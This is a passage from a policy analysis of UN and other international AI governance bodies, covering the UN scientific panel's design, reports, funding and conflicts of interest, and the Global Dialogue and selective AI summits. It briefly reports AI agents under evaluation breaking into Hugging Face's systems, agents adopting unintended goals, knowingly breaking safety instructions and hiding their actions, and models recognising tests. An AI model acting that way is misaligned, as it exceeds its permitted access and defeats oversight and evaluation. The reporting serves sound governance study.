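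A further 72 member states, more than a third of the total, did not take part in the vote. The Envoy essay notes that small island states and smaller African countries were especially likely to be absent, and suggests that absence often signals quiet dissatisfaction. More ordinary explanations are that small missions cannot attend every meeting and that states lose their vote if they fall far enough behind on their UN contributions. The Group of 77's statement of support is also evidence against reading the absences as a protest by developing countries.

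### How much influence governments should have

The panel's design was a compromise, and some of its features owe more to disagreement than to planning. In 2025, while governments were still negotiating, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, put forward a structure with a formal role for governments. It had three levels:

- An advisory council of forty member states would approve the experts and the annual report.
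- A committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no direct ties to government or industry, would draft the annual report.
- Four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each would report twice a year on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, its accessibility, and its bearing on the UN's development goals.

The aim was to combine rigour with legitimacy by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who give political consent. A single government on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would take two thirds of the members. If the members could not all agree on the report as a whole, a two-thirds majority would be enough to approve it.

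The result would depend heavily on how the council's forty seats were distributed. An amendment would need 27 votes, so any 14 states could block one, and any 14 could also block the report. If the council had the same regional split as the present panel, its 15 Western members could do either without allies. If seats followed each region's share of UN membership, the Western group would have only six, and Africa's 11 members would need three allies. Negotiators would have had a strong reason to fight over the council's seats because, unlike the experts' seats, they would have given governments votes.

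Morse and her co-authors also wanted to use industry's knowledge while limiting its control. In their full paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they recommended an advisory council of AI developers and other companies to keep the experts informed about new risks, and a second council for civil society. They would allow up to three people with ties to industry in each working group, but none on the main committee.

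The Carnegie Endowment suggested separate assessment tracks in 2024, so that a single body would not have to do everything. There are now two tracks, the safety report and the UN panel, with different rules and memberships, but some people have had roles in both. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was also the UN's nominee on the safety report's advisory panel in 2025.

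*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 analysis by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes why the governments rejected a council. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Countries of the global north strongly opposed any channel for government influence. One likely reason for the split is that every country has diplomats, but relatively few have AI researchers with an international reputation, so a role for governments is more attractive to countries that expect to have few experts on the panel.

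Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it is, because four members work mainly for such companies in the United States. The published biographies list members at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Oweke also says that governments wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance because they compete for money and mandates on AI. Governments wanted the secretariat to draw on several agencies rather than be left to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office coordinates it.

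In Oweke's account, the panel's greatest weakness is its lack of rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which established who would write the reports but not how the forty members would reach conclusions. A plenary of governments decides such rules for the IPCC. On the AI panel, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to produce annual reports while working out how members will select evidence, review drafts and resolve disputes. Oweke also presents this as an opportunity, because the panel can choose its own methods without asking governments.

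### The preliminary report of July 2026

At the panel's first meeting, Guterres gave the members "a few months" to establish working methods, set priorities and deliver an assessment, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The members released a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Global Dialogue's first full session. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote it in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty meetings online. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit it. To protect the panel's independence, they answered to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters.

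The panel's main warning is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Developers know much more about their systems than outsiders do and design most of the safety tests themselves. Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results harder to trust.

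Much of the report concerns countries that use AI without building it. The panel argues that these countries may gain access to AI while losing control over its standards and safeguards. It notes that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit local forms of misuse, such as an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. The panel also describes an Indian programme in which AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the people found to have the disease.

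Nobody has published a record of which members contributed these passages, so whether the panel's wide membership explains them is a guess. The connection is plausible, and the scam example in particular reads like local knowledge. However, the safety report, written almost entirely by people who work in Western countries, also points out that most tests use only English.

The panel's task also limits what its membership can achieve, because members review existing research and do not carry out new studies. They acknowledge that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Economic studies are skewed towards advanced economies, large companies and formal jobs. To illustrate how AI's effects on employment differ between countries, the panel compares two rich countries, the United States and Denmark. Young workers in exposed occupations have seen a relative fall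 in employment of roughly 15% in the United States, while the effect in Denmark is close to zero. A member from Uganda can point out that no comparable study covers street traders in Kampala, but cannot fill that gap through the panel's work.

### Criticism of the report's topics and methods

A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent. They work at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum was a member of the UN advisory body that first proposed the panel. They asked why the report gives prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks, and less attention to inequality and the everyday harms of existing systems. These priorities resemble the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They pointed out that readers cannot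 tell whether a topic ranks highly because the evidence is strong or because of who took part, though they did not question anyone's integrity.

The complaint about balance is only partly convincing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its main evidence under eight headings. Two deal chiefly with advancing capabilities and with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Four concern the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, unequal access to it, and the local conditions it needs to be useful. The other two cover human rights and the erosion of shared facts. The emphasis on advanced AI is more visible in how the panel and the UN present the work. The web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* describes the report's "central warning" as the failure of safeguards to keep pace with capabilities.

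The complaint about method is harder to answer. Five months earlier, Britain had urged the panel to publish its procedures, and Oweke had raised the same gap in June. The Umeå researchers found no explanation in the report of how the panel chose topics or what it did when members disagreed. The panel says the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. But part of the panel's job is to document scientific disagreement, and a general statement of consensus hides the differences of perspective that a panel with 37 nationalities is supposed to provide. If the members from Senegal and Singapore had disagreed about open-weight models, for example, a government deciding whether to rely on such models would benefit from knowing why.

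Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, then relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. This is difficult to avoid when reviewing existing research, because few outsiders can examine the systems. The panel could still label such evidence and explain how much weight it carried, which is close to what Tucker and colleagues recommend.

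Another criticism concerns the line between describing a problem and promoting a solution. The panel suggested that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help" countries to pool money and computing power. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, an article in Tech Policy Press, noted that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. The panel's wording was cautious and limited to a single sentence. But the panel is supposed to be non-prescriptive and independent of the UN, so even mild support for a proposal by the Secretary-General, who selected its members, is awkward.

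### The September brief on AI agents

Annual reports are too slow for some developments, so the panel can also publish short thematic briefs. Oweke notes that these go through less scientific scrutiny. The first brief covered an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel released an unedited advance version of the brief on 21 September, as national leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

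In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the incident combined three conditions that researchers associate with losing control of AI: a goal its designers did not intend, the capability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat uncertainty as a sign of safety either. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one organisation could spread across borders.

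The brief showed an advantage of keeping governments out of the drafting. Forty people from 37 countries commented on a politically sensitive incident at an American company about two months after it happened, without needing the US government's consent. If a council of governments had been allowed to amend the text, the brief might have attracted more political support, but it probably would not have been ready for the leaders' meeting.

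The panel's first brief also blurred the division of labour with the safety report. Bengio had narrowed that report to emerging risks partly to complement the UN panel, but the panel then chose one of those risks, loss of control, as the subject of its brief. The incident was important enough to justify the choice. Still, governments that had asked for attention to capacity-building could reasonably ask how the panel chooses its subjects, which is difficult to answer without published procedures.

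### Conflicts of interest

Resolution 79/325 does not require anyone to publish the interests that candidates and members disclose. Tucker and colleagues contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The Umeå group wants the AI panel to publish full declarations and to set up a committee that can exclude members from work in which they have an interest. Under such rules, the member employed by Meta might have to stay out of a chapter on open-weight models, because Meta has released such models.

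Funding raises a similar problem. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encourages voluntary donations, which donors must disclose. When Guterres presented the forty names, a South African journalist asked how an organisation running out of money could pay for the panel. Guterres replied that he had no doubt it would find funding. The donors named in the preliminary report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation whose money comes from the technology industry. The report does not give the amounts or any conditions on the donations. Three rich countries therefore help pay for a panel whose members mostly come from elsewhere. Tucker and colleagues see no evidence that donors have influenced the findings, but they would prefer a common fund, so that no government's money could be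 linked to a particular report.

The dispute sharpened in September. The British news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems the panel assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). The UN's general position is that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial.

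Ties to a company's funders do not prove that the panel altered a finding, and its brief on the Hugging Face incident was unflattering to OpenAI. But critics disagree about which findings would serve the industry. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that warnings of existential risk are free advertising because they present the companies' products as extraordinarily powerful. On that view, even a severe report could suit the companies it criticises. The tone of the panel's reports therefore cannot show whether its members are impartial. Published declarations of interest, with rules on when members must step aside, would let governments judge for themselves before the next annual report, planned for May 2027 in New York.

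## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: a forum open to every state

The UN panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that every UN member state may attend. Because no host chooses the countries, no government can complain that the rules exclude it, as most could about the safety report's advisory panel. But a government still has to send someone, that person has to get a chance to speak, and what they say carries more weight if they can make commitments on the government's behalf. About 30 member states apparently sent nobody to the first full session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the United States sent an adviser rather than a minister.

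### What the co-chairs control

Under UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325, the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary of the session. Governments do not negotiate the outcome and have no right to remove sentences from the summary, but the summary does not bind them.

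The United Nations defends this design as a way for every country to take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation. This argument has some merit, because negotiating a text takes lawyers, drafting experience and enough people to sit through long meetings, and rich countries have more of all three. A country needs only one person to make a statement. The drawback is that a minister can express support for sharing computing power with poorer countries without promising any.

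The co-chairs control the agenda and the summary, so their appointment is a form of representation. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the 2026 session. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an article by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights in the technology industry, interprets the choice as an effort to move attention away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. The Assembly's president has appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis for 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

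None of these four countries belongs to the Western group or is in Africa. South Korea must be the "developed" country of the 2027 pair, although Tandon's definition for climate scientists would place it in the global south.

### How many countries came to Geneva

Published attendance figures range from "over 100" countries to all 193 member states. The most reliable is probably the one in the co-chairs' summary. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, lists delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers, more than 3,000 participants and more than 1,000 organisations. The UN gives the same figures and adds that six heads of state or government attended.

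The higher figures seem to count different things. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports attendance of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation FES, also gives more than 170 countries, but its total of about 4,000 people explicitly includes academics, companies and civil society. A country could therefore be in that count because a researcher attended, even if its government sent no delegation.

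All 193 UN members could attend the Dialogue. The UN states that it "brings together all 193" members, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all of them sat at the same table. Neither statement can be literally true if only 163 countries sent delegations.

The participant totals are harder to reconcile. At the opening, one of the co-chairs said there were more than 4,000 participants, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two days later, at a meeting described in Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026), the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said there were 2,200, from over 100 countries. The larger number may include people who registered but did not attend, but this is only a guess, and it would not explain the figure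 of more than 3,000 in the later summary.

If all 163 delegations came from member states, 30 members were absent. If the count includes observers such as the Holy See, slightly more were absent. The UN's account of the session does not list the attending or absent countries, so it is impossible to tell how well each region was represented. For example, Africa's representation ratio by states could range from about 0.5 (if all 30 absentees were African) to about 1.2 (if none were).

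When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February, 72 states did not vote. Even without a list of the states that came to Geneva five months later, the total shows that at least 40 or so of those 72 sent a delegation. This makes it less likely that most of the 72 stayed away from the vote because they objected to the UN's work on AI.

### Travel, speaking time and parallel sessions

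The General Assembly set aside no money to bring delegates from poorer countries. It asked governments, companies and foundations to pay for travel voluntarily and to let the UN publish their contributions. Four donors gave money or help in kind for the Geneva session. The Slovak foreign ministry was the only government donor, and the others were the ASEAN Foundation and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. When critics complained that the Dialogue had not accommodated every member state, Tammsaar pointed to these efforts to pay for people who could not otherwise travel. Cost may therefore explain some absences, but the UN has not given reasons for any of them.

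Holding the Dialogue in Geneva alongside two other UN technology meetings probably helped some delegations and overloaded others. It took place just before the AI for Good summit and during the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, so a ministry could cover all three with one trip. But its delegate might have had to choose between simultaneous sessions, as the Dialogue alone had 12 official sessions and 59 side events.

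The UN says it designed the programme with smaller delegations in mind and ran no more than two thematic discussions at a time. But according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the discussion on safe and trustworthy AI took place at the same hour as the one on human rights. A large delegation could send specialists to both, while a country with a single delegate had to miss one.

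Speakers in the thematic discussions had to sign up in advance. Governments also had a separate plenary for national statements, and the list of speakers ran over from the first day into the second. Delegations could email their statements for publication on the Dialogue's website, so a government could put its position on record without speaking. But other delegates would have to look it up and could not respond to it in the room.

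### Ministers and advisers

The 163 delegations included six heads of state or government and somewhat over 60 ministers, so diplomats or officials probably led more than half of them. An automatic transcript of the second afternoon, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, shows that the first speakers in that afternoon's government plenary included ministers from Germany, Chad, Thailand, Indonesia, Chile, the Maldives, Rwanda and Iraq. Chad, Thailand, the Maldives and Iraq have no nominee on the safety report's advisory panel.

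Several of these ministers described problems that a typical meeting of the leading AI states would probably spend little time on. The minister from the Maldives, where about half a million people live on scattered islands, said that the quality of a public service should not depend on how far someone lives from the capital. He wanted help with data systems and skilled staff before more AI applications. Chad's minister acknowledged that the country had no general framework for AI and asked for cooperation that took account of each country's means. Rwanda's minister said that different rules in every African market made it hard for the continent's companies to grow.

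The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, according to Tanner and colleagues, was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who emphasised adoption of AI, economic growth and liberty. She attended even though her government had opposed both the panel and the Dialogue. But an adviser is less able than a minister to make a new offer or respond to one from another country. Tanner and colleagues do not give the rank of China's delegation, so their account does not show which of the two leading AI states was represented at a more senior level.

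A speaker's rank is an imperfect guide to their authority. The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, was also an official, but he heads the European Commission's department for digital technology and spoke for 27 governments that share a detailed AI law. A minister from a small state may have full authority to commit that state but no influence over the companies that build advanced models. In a meeting that produces no commitments, sending a low-ranking delegation mainly signals how much a government expects from the process. Low rank would be a greater handicap if the Dialogue began to negotiate.

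### Capacity-building or safety first

Before the session, the UN held six months of consultations and invited written submissions until 30 April 2026. It received 1,532 submissions from organisations and individuals in all five regional groups. On the submission form, the UN asked respondents which of the resolution's seven themes reflected their priorities for urgent action, as the OECD's submission (2026) shows. The themes include safe and trustworthy AI, capacity-building, human rights, human oversight and open-source software.

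Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN's opening press release, which the South African news site IT-Online reproduced. The release does not explain how the UN turned the answers into rankings, or give the number of submissions from each group or a breakdown by region. The UN must have recorded where respondents came from, however, to know that every region had taken part.

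Developing countries' governments have reason to put capacity first. In a statement on the Dialogue, the G77, their negotiating bloc, called the lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills a fundamental challenge. The South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Indonesia's minister summed up her position in Geneva as "capacity before compliance", meaning that countries need the means to use and oversee AI before others ask them to meet common rules.

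The contrast between governments and everyone else may be a contrast between poorer and richer countries. Suppose 99 governments replied and 66 of them belonged to the G77, in line with its share of UN members. If all 66 chose capacity-building and the other 33 chose safety, governments would rank capacity-building first by two to one. Even if companies, universities and campaign groups all agreed with their own governments, they would rank safety first overall if most of those that replied were in rich countries.

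There is a little evidence for this. GSA (2026), a submission from a civil society coalition called the Global South Alliance, asked the Dialogue to advance financing and capacity-building and suggested a way to track the money. One submission is not enough to confirm the pattern, but the UN has published the others, so a researcher could count them by region as well as type of respondent.

The two priorities also overlap, since a regulator that cannot test a model has both a safety problem and a capacity problem. The Maldives' minister listed institutions able to govern AI "with confidence" among the foundations his country needed. For a country that needs such institutions, funding a testing laboratory would serve both aims, while a data centre might serve only one.

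### What the summary recorded

The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page sets out:

- AI could help development and improve people's lives if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
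- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

Capacity is part of the first point and all of the second. Safety has no point of its own and appears only in the references to risks and to harms to children, although it had a thematic discussion and most groups outside government had ranked it first. The emphasis may reflect what most delegations talked about, or the co-chairs may have found less agreement on safety. The governments did not negotiate the summary, so its wording is weak evidence of what any one of them accepts. Few governments would object to any of the four points in principle, and none of the points specifies an amount of money, a deadline or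 a responsible body.

The more specific proposals came from UN officials. The Secretary-General announced a pledge on child safety and a network to support capacity-building, and he repeated his call for a Global Fund for AI. A UN website lists more than 350 voluntary commitments, announcements and initiatives connected with the Dialogue. UN agencies also used the session to present their own work. A UNESCO official reported 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 of them involved more than one body. A ministry looking for help may struggle to find the right programme among hundreds of small ones, and even a forum without a budget could plausibly encourage better coordination.

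### Participants' verdicts

Before the session, Tammsaar hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. Two days after the opening, he described a more modest achievement, a UN platform where institutions could exchange views. He wanted the second session to be more substantial and aim for practical results.

Specialists who met on 23 July at the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a discussion series that keeps speakers anonymous, were mostly positive about the Dialogue but divided. Tanner and colleagues report that more than one saw the session as the first real chance for governments of the global south to influence the direction of AI governance. Some thought the scientific panel's report had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the discussion abstract and did not see what it would lead to, given the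 coming change of leadership at the UN and the tensions between major powers. The specialists agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of making progress.

Civil society groups had more complaints about access. At the meeting where Tammsaar spoke, several organisations said they had not had a chance to engage, and participants described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". They also wanted to know how the organisers chose contributors and used their submissions. The Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, accepted that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. She thought the regional consultations had worked better for this reason.

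Five coalitions made similar points in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed the session as an important start but found little opportunity to talk directly with governments. They asked the secretariat to help people from the global south get visas, to confirm speakers properly and to give at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted a way for people who could not attend or did not get to speak to contribute.

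These groups stand to gain from larger roles, and giving them more time could leave less for ministers from small states. Their complaint about the lack of exchange still matters because it applies to governments too. In a series of prepared statements, Chad and Germany can each state their position, but neither has to answer the other. A state that is rarely invited elsewhere does benefit, mainly by being heard.

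### Common understandings in 2027

The second session will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, unlike those of the first session, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. They must consider the summaries of earlier sessions and contributions from companies, researchers and civil society. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

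These consultations are the closest the Dialogue comes to negotiation, so a government could lose more by missing them than it did by missing the Geneva meeting. If a ministry has no one available to comment on a draft, the text might end up with little on capacity-building. Some small states may find it easier to attend in New York, because governments take part through their UN missions and nearly every member has one there. But following several rounds of consultations still takes more staff time than delivering a statement.

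The resolution does not specify whether every government must accept an understanding for it to count as common. The co-chairs, South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, will have to decide whether to seek consensus, as UN negotiators often do. If they do, the United States could insist on weak wording or refuse to join. If they go ahead without the United States, they could write a stronger text, but it would lack American support.

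They may also be preparing the last session, because the resolution names venues only for 2026 and 2027 and the Dialogue might not be renewed after the review. Participants in the July discussion noted that it had a mandate for just one more meeting, which is shorter than the panel's mandate. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue after Geneva, but people who respond to a consultation are likely to value the process. The General Assembly will decide, and the governments that stayed away from Geneva will each have a vote there.

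## AI summits and forums limited to chosen countries

About 30 states sent nobody to Geneva, although they had been invited. Most other forums on AI admit only the governments that a host or the existing members choose. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that 118 of the 193 UN member states had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

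### How the UN arrived at 118

The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the OECD and those of the G20, a group of large economies, both from 2019
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that supports joint work on AI
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty between 2022 and 2024
- a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies
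- the declaration from the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the ministers' statement from the Seoul summit in 2024

A state counted as a participant only if its own government had endorsed the text. Membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough. The table shows how many states in each UN regional group had joined none of the seven.

| Regional group | States in none of the seven | Share of the group |
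|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and Others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

These figures depend heavily on which initiatives are counted. Andorra and San Marino count as participants because they belong to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, although neither has any influence in AI. Belarus, which is not a member, appears to be the only Eastern European state left out.

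The advisory body also found that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives. That was the maximum possible, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and the G7 has seven member countries. China, one of the two leading AI states, had joined only two, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration, so by this measure it was closer to the excluded countries than to the G7.

The advisory body's sample left out texts that the UN itself had adopted, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, so including either would have reduced the 118 to zero. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a UN press release that describes the 118 as missing "altogether", which is true only of the sample. The advisory body was arguing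 for new UN forums, and leaving out UN texts helped its case. Still, the figure is a fair measure of how few states the selective forums had admitted by 2024.

By 2024, 75 countries had joined at least one of the seven initiatives in the sample, and 118 had joined none. In February 2026, 86 countries signed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit, so at least 11 of the signatories were among the 118. If the declaration were counted as an eighth initiative, at most 107 countries would be in none.

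Signing a text does not show that a government helped to write it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which predates the New Delhi summit, credits India and the African Union with actively shaping the results of the Paris summit, but finds that a few countries dominate the choice of topics and that more than 100 have no meaningful voice. ITU also notes that in 2024, while India was its chair, the Global Partnership on AI, one of the older initiatives, called for a more diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries".

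### Guests and signatories at the four summits

The Bletchley summit was the first in a series in which each host decides whom to invite. The table compares the first four summits. The third column shows how many governments signed the main text, and the fourth lists any leading AI state that did not.

| Summit | Who was invited | Who signed | Leading AI state outside the text |
|---|---|---|---|
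| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 30 governments | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU for the leaders' session, a larger group for the ministers' meeting | Leaders' declaration: ten countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Delegates from about 100 countries | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States |
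| New Delhi, February 2026 | Delegates from more than 100 countries | 86 countries and two international organisations at first, with a few more later | None |

South Korea and Britain, which hosted the Seoul summit, kept the ministers' meeting at about the size of the Bletchley summit. They also held a much smaller leaders' session with the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. France and its co-chair India then opened the Paris summit to about three times as many countries as Bletchley.

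China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign its text. Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit, but the United States did not sign the text there. By attending, both governments could hear the discussion and object to the wording, which uninvited countries could not do. Britain, which had started the summit series, also declined to sign in Paris. It complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little on national security.

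The United States and China, the two leading AI states, both signed the New Delhi declaration without having settled their differences. The declaration is voluntary, so signing it committed them to little. In the same week, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. According to a machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026), the American speaker in the ministers' session used his time to announce a larger programme of AI exports. China's vice minister for science was on the list of participants for that session but did not speak.

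The same transcript shows that the summit's reach had widened since Bletchley. Ministers or senior officials from seven African countries spoke: Botswana, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Two years earlier, a total of six African states were in at least one of the advisory body's seven initiatives. Cuba, Russia and Tajikistan also spoke, and Cuba and Russia criticised sanctions.

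### Did the wider guest list change the subject?

The Bletchley Declaration dealt mainly with risks from the most advanced AI, such as possible use in cyberattacks or loss of human control. The leaders in Seoul added innovation and inclusion to safety. In Paris, the main text covered access to AI, jobs and the environment. India organised its summit around "people, planet, and progress", and most speakers in the ministers' session talked about using AI in health, schools, farming and public services.

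Many of the newly invited countries asked for different things, though this alone does not show that they changed the agenda. Costa Rica's minister told the New Delhi summit that Latin America supplies 35% of the world's lithium and 40% of its copper but risks having no part in governing AI or profiting from it. Tajikistan's minister promoted his country's hydropower to companies that build data centres. Governments were also the only group to put capacity-building first in the UN's consultation before the Global Dialogue, and most UN members are developing countries.

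The order of events does not fit this explanation well. The agenda began to widen in Seoul, before the guest list did. The strongest push away from safety then came from the United States, which had been at every summit, so it did not depend on a change in the guest list. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance, whose government had taken office three weeks earlier, said he had come to discuss the opportunities of AI instead of its safety.

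Some of the countries originally invited also wanted to discuss access. Kenya attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley, and in New Delhi its minister gave one of the most detailed accounts of what poorer countries lack, including affordable computing power and data that represents their people. He argued that AI systems that cannot handle Kiswahili will not serve Kenyans fairly. Kenya may have held the same view in 2023, but the British agenda gave it less reason to raise it.

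The most likely common cause is the host, which chooses both the topics and the guests. Britain wanted to discuss extreme risks and invited governments it thought relevant to them. India wanted to show that AI could help poorer countries develop, so it had reason to invite as many of them as it could. Four summits are too few to separate the host's influence from that of the guests, but comparing what the same countries said at each summit would help. If Brazil and Kenya asked for the same things every time, the agenda probably changed because the hosts gave those requests more space.

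Safety was one of the main themes at the Global Dialogue, which every UN member could attend. The much smaller forums led by the United States and China deal mostly with trade, technology and development. These examples are further evidence against the idea that small groups discuss safety while large ones discuss development.

### The G7 and its guests

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. Its members decide who belongs, and other states have no procedure for applying. The country that hosts the annual summit can invite guests, but only for that summit.

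France hosted the 2026 summit in Évian in June. According to Tanner and colleagues, it included Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the discussions as partner countries. In an unprecedented step, France also invited AI executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Salesforce and several start-ups, who discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. An American company could therefore put its case to seven heads of government in person, while the governments of Bangladesh and Ethiopia, two countries with a combined population of about 300 million, could not.

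The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, which are political promises with no means of enforcement. The one most relevant to AI, on children, called for systems suited to the user's age and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The leaders also wanted to replace their separate national rules with compatible ones. If they succeed, companies elsewhere may find it cheaper to follow the same rules than to build a separate product for each market. Parents outside the G7 might welcome the protection, but their governments would have had no part in deciding what is suitable for a child.

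The G7's main AI project since 2023 has been the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies voluntarily report how they manage risks. Ministers updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' declarations a month later did not mention it.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China have each started a forum. The US State Department launched the American one, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. Governments join by signing a non-binding declaration on cooperation along the technology supply chain. The State Department coordinates the initiative, so in practice a country probably needs American approval to join.

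At a summit in Washington in June 2026, ten partners joined Pax Silica: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24. Taiwan, which most states do not recognise, endorsed the Pax Silica principles in a separate joint statement, and more than 12 "affiliate" countries took part without signing. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a statement supporting AI policies that promote growth. At least 11 of these 35 nations were therefore not full members of Pax Silica.

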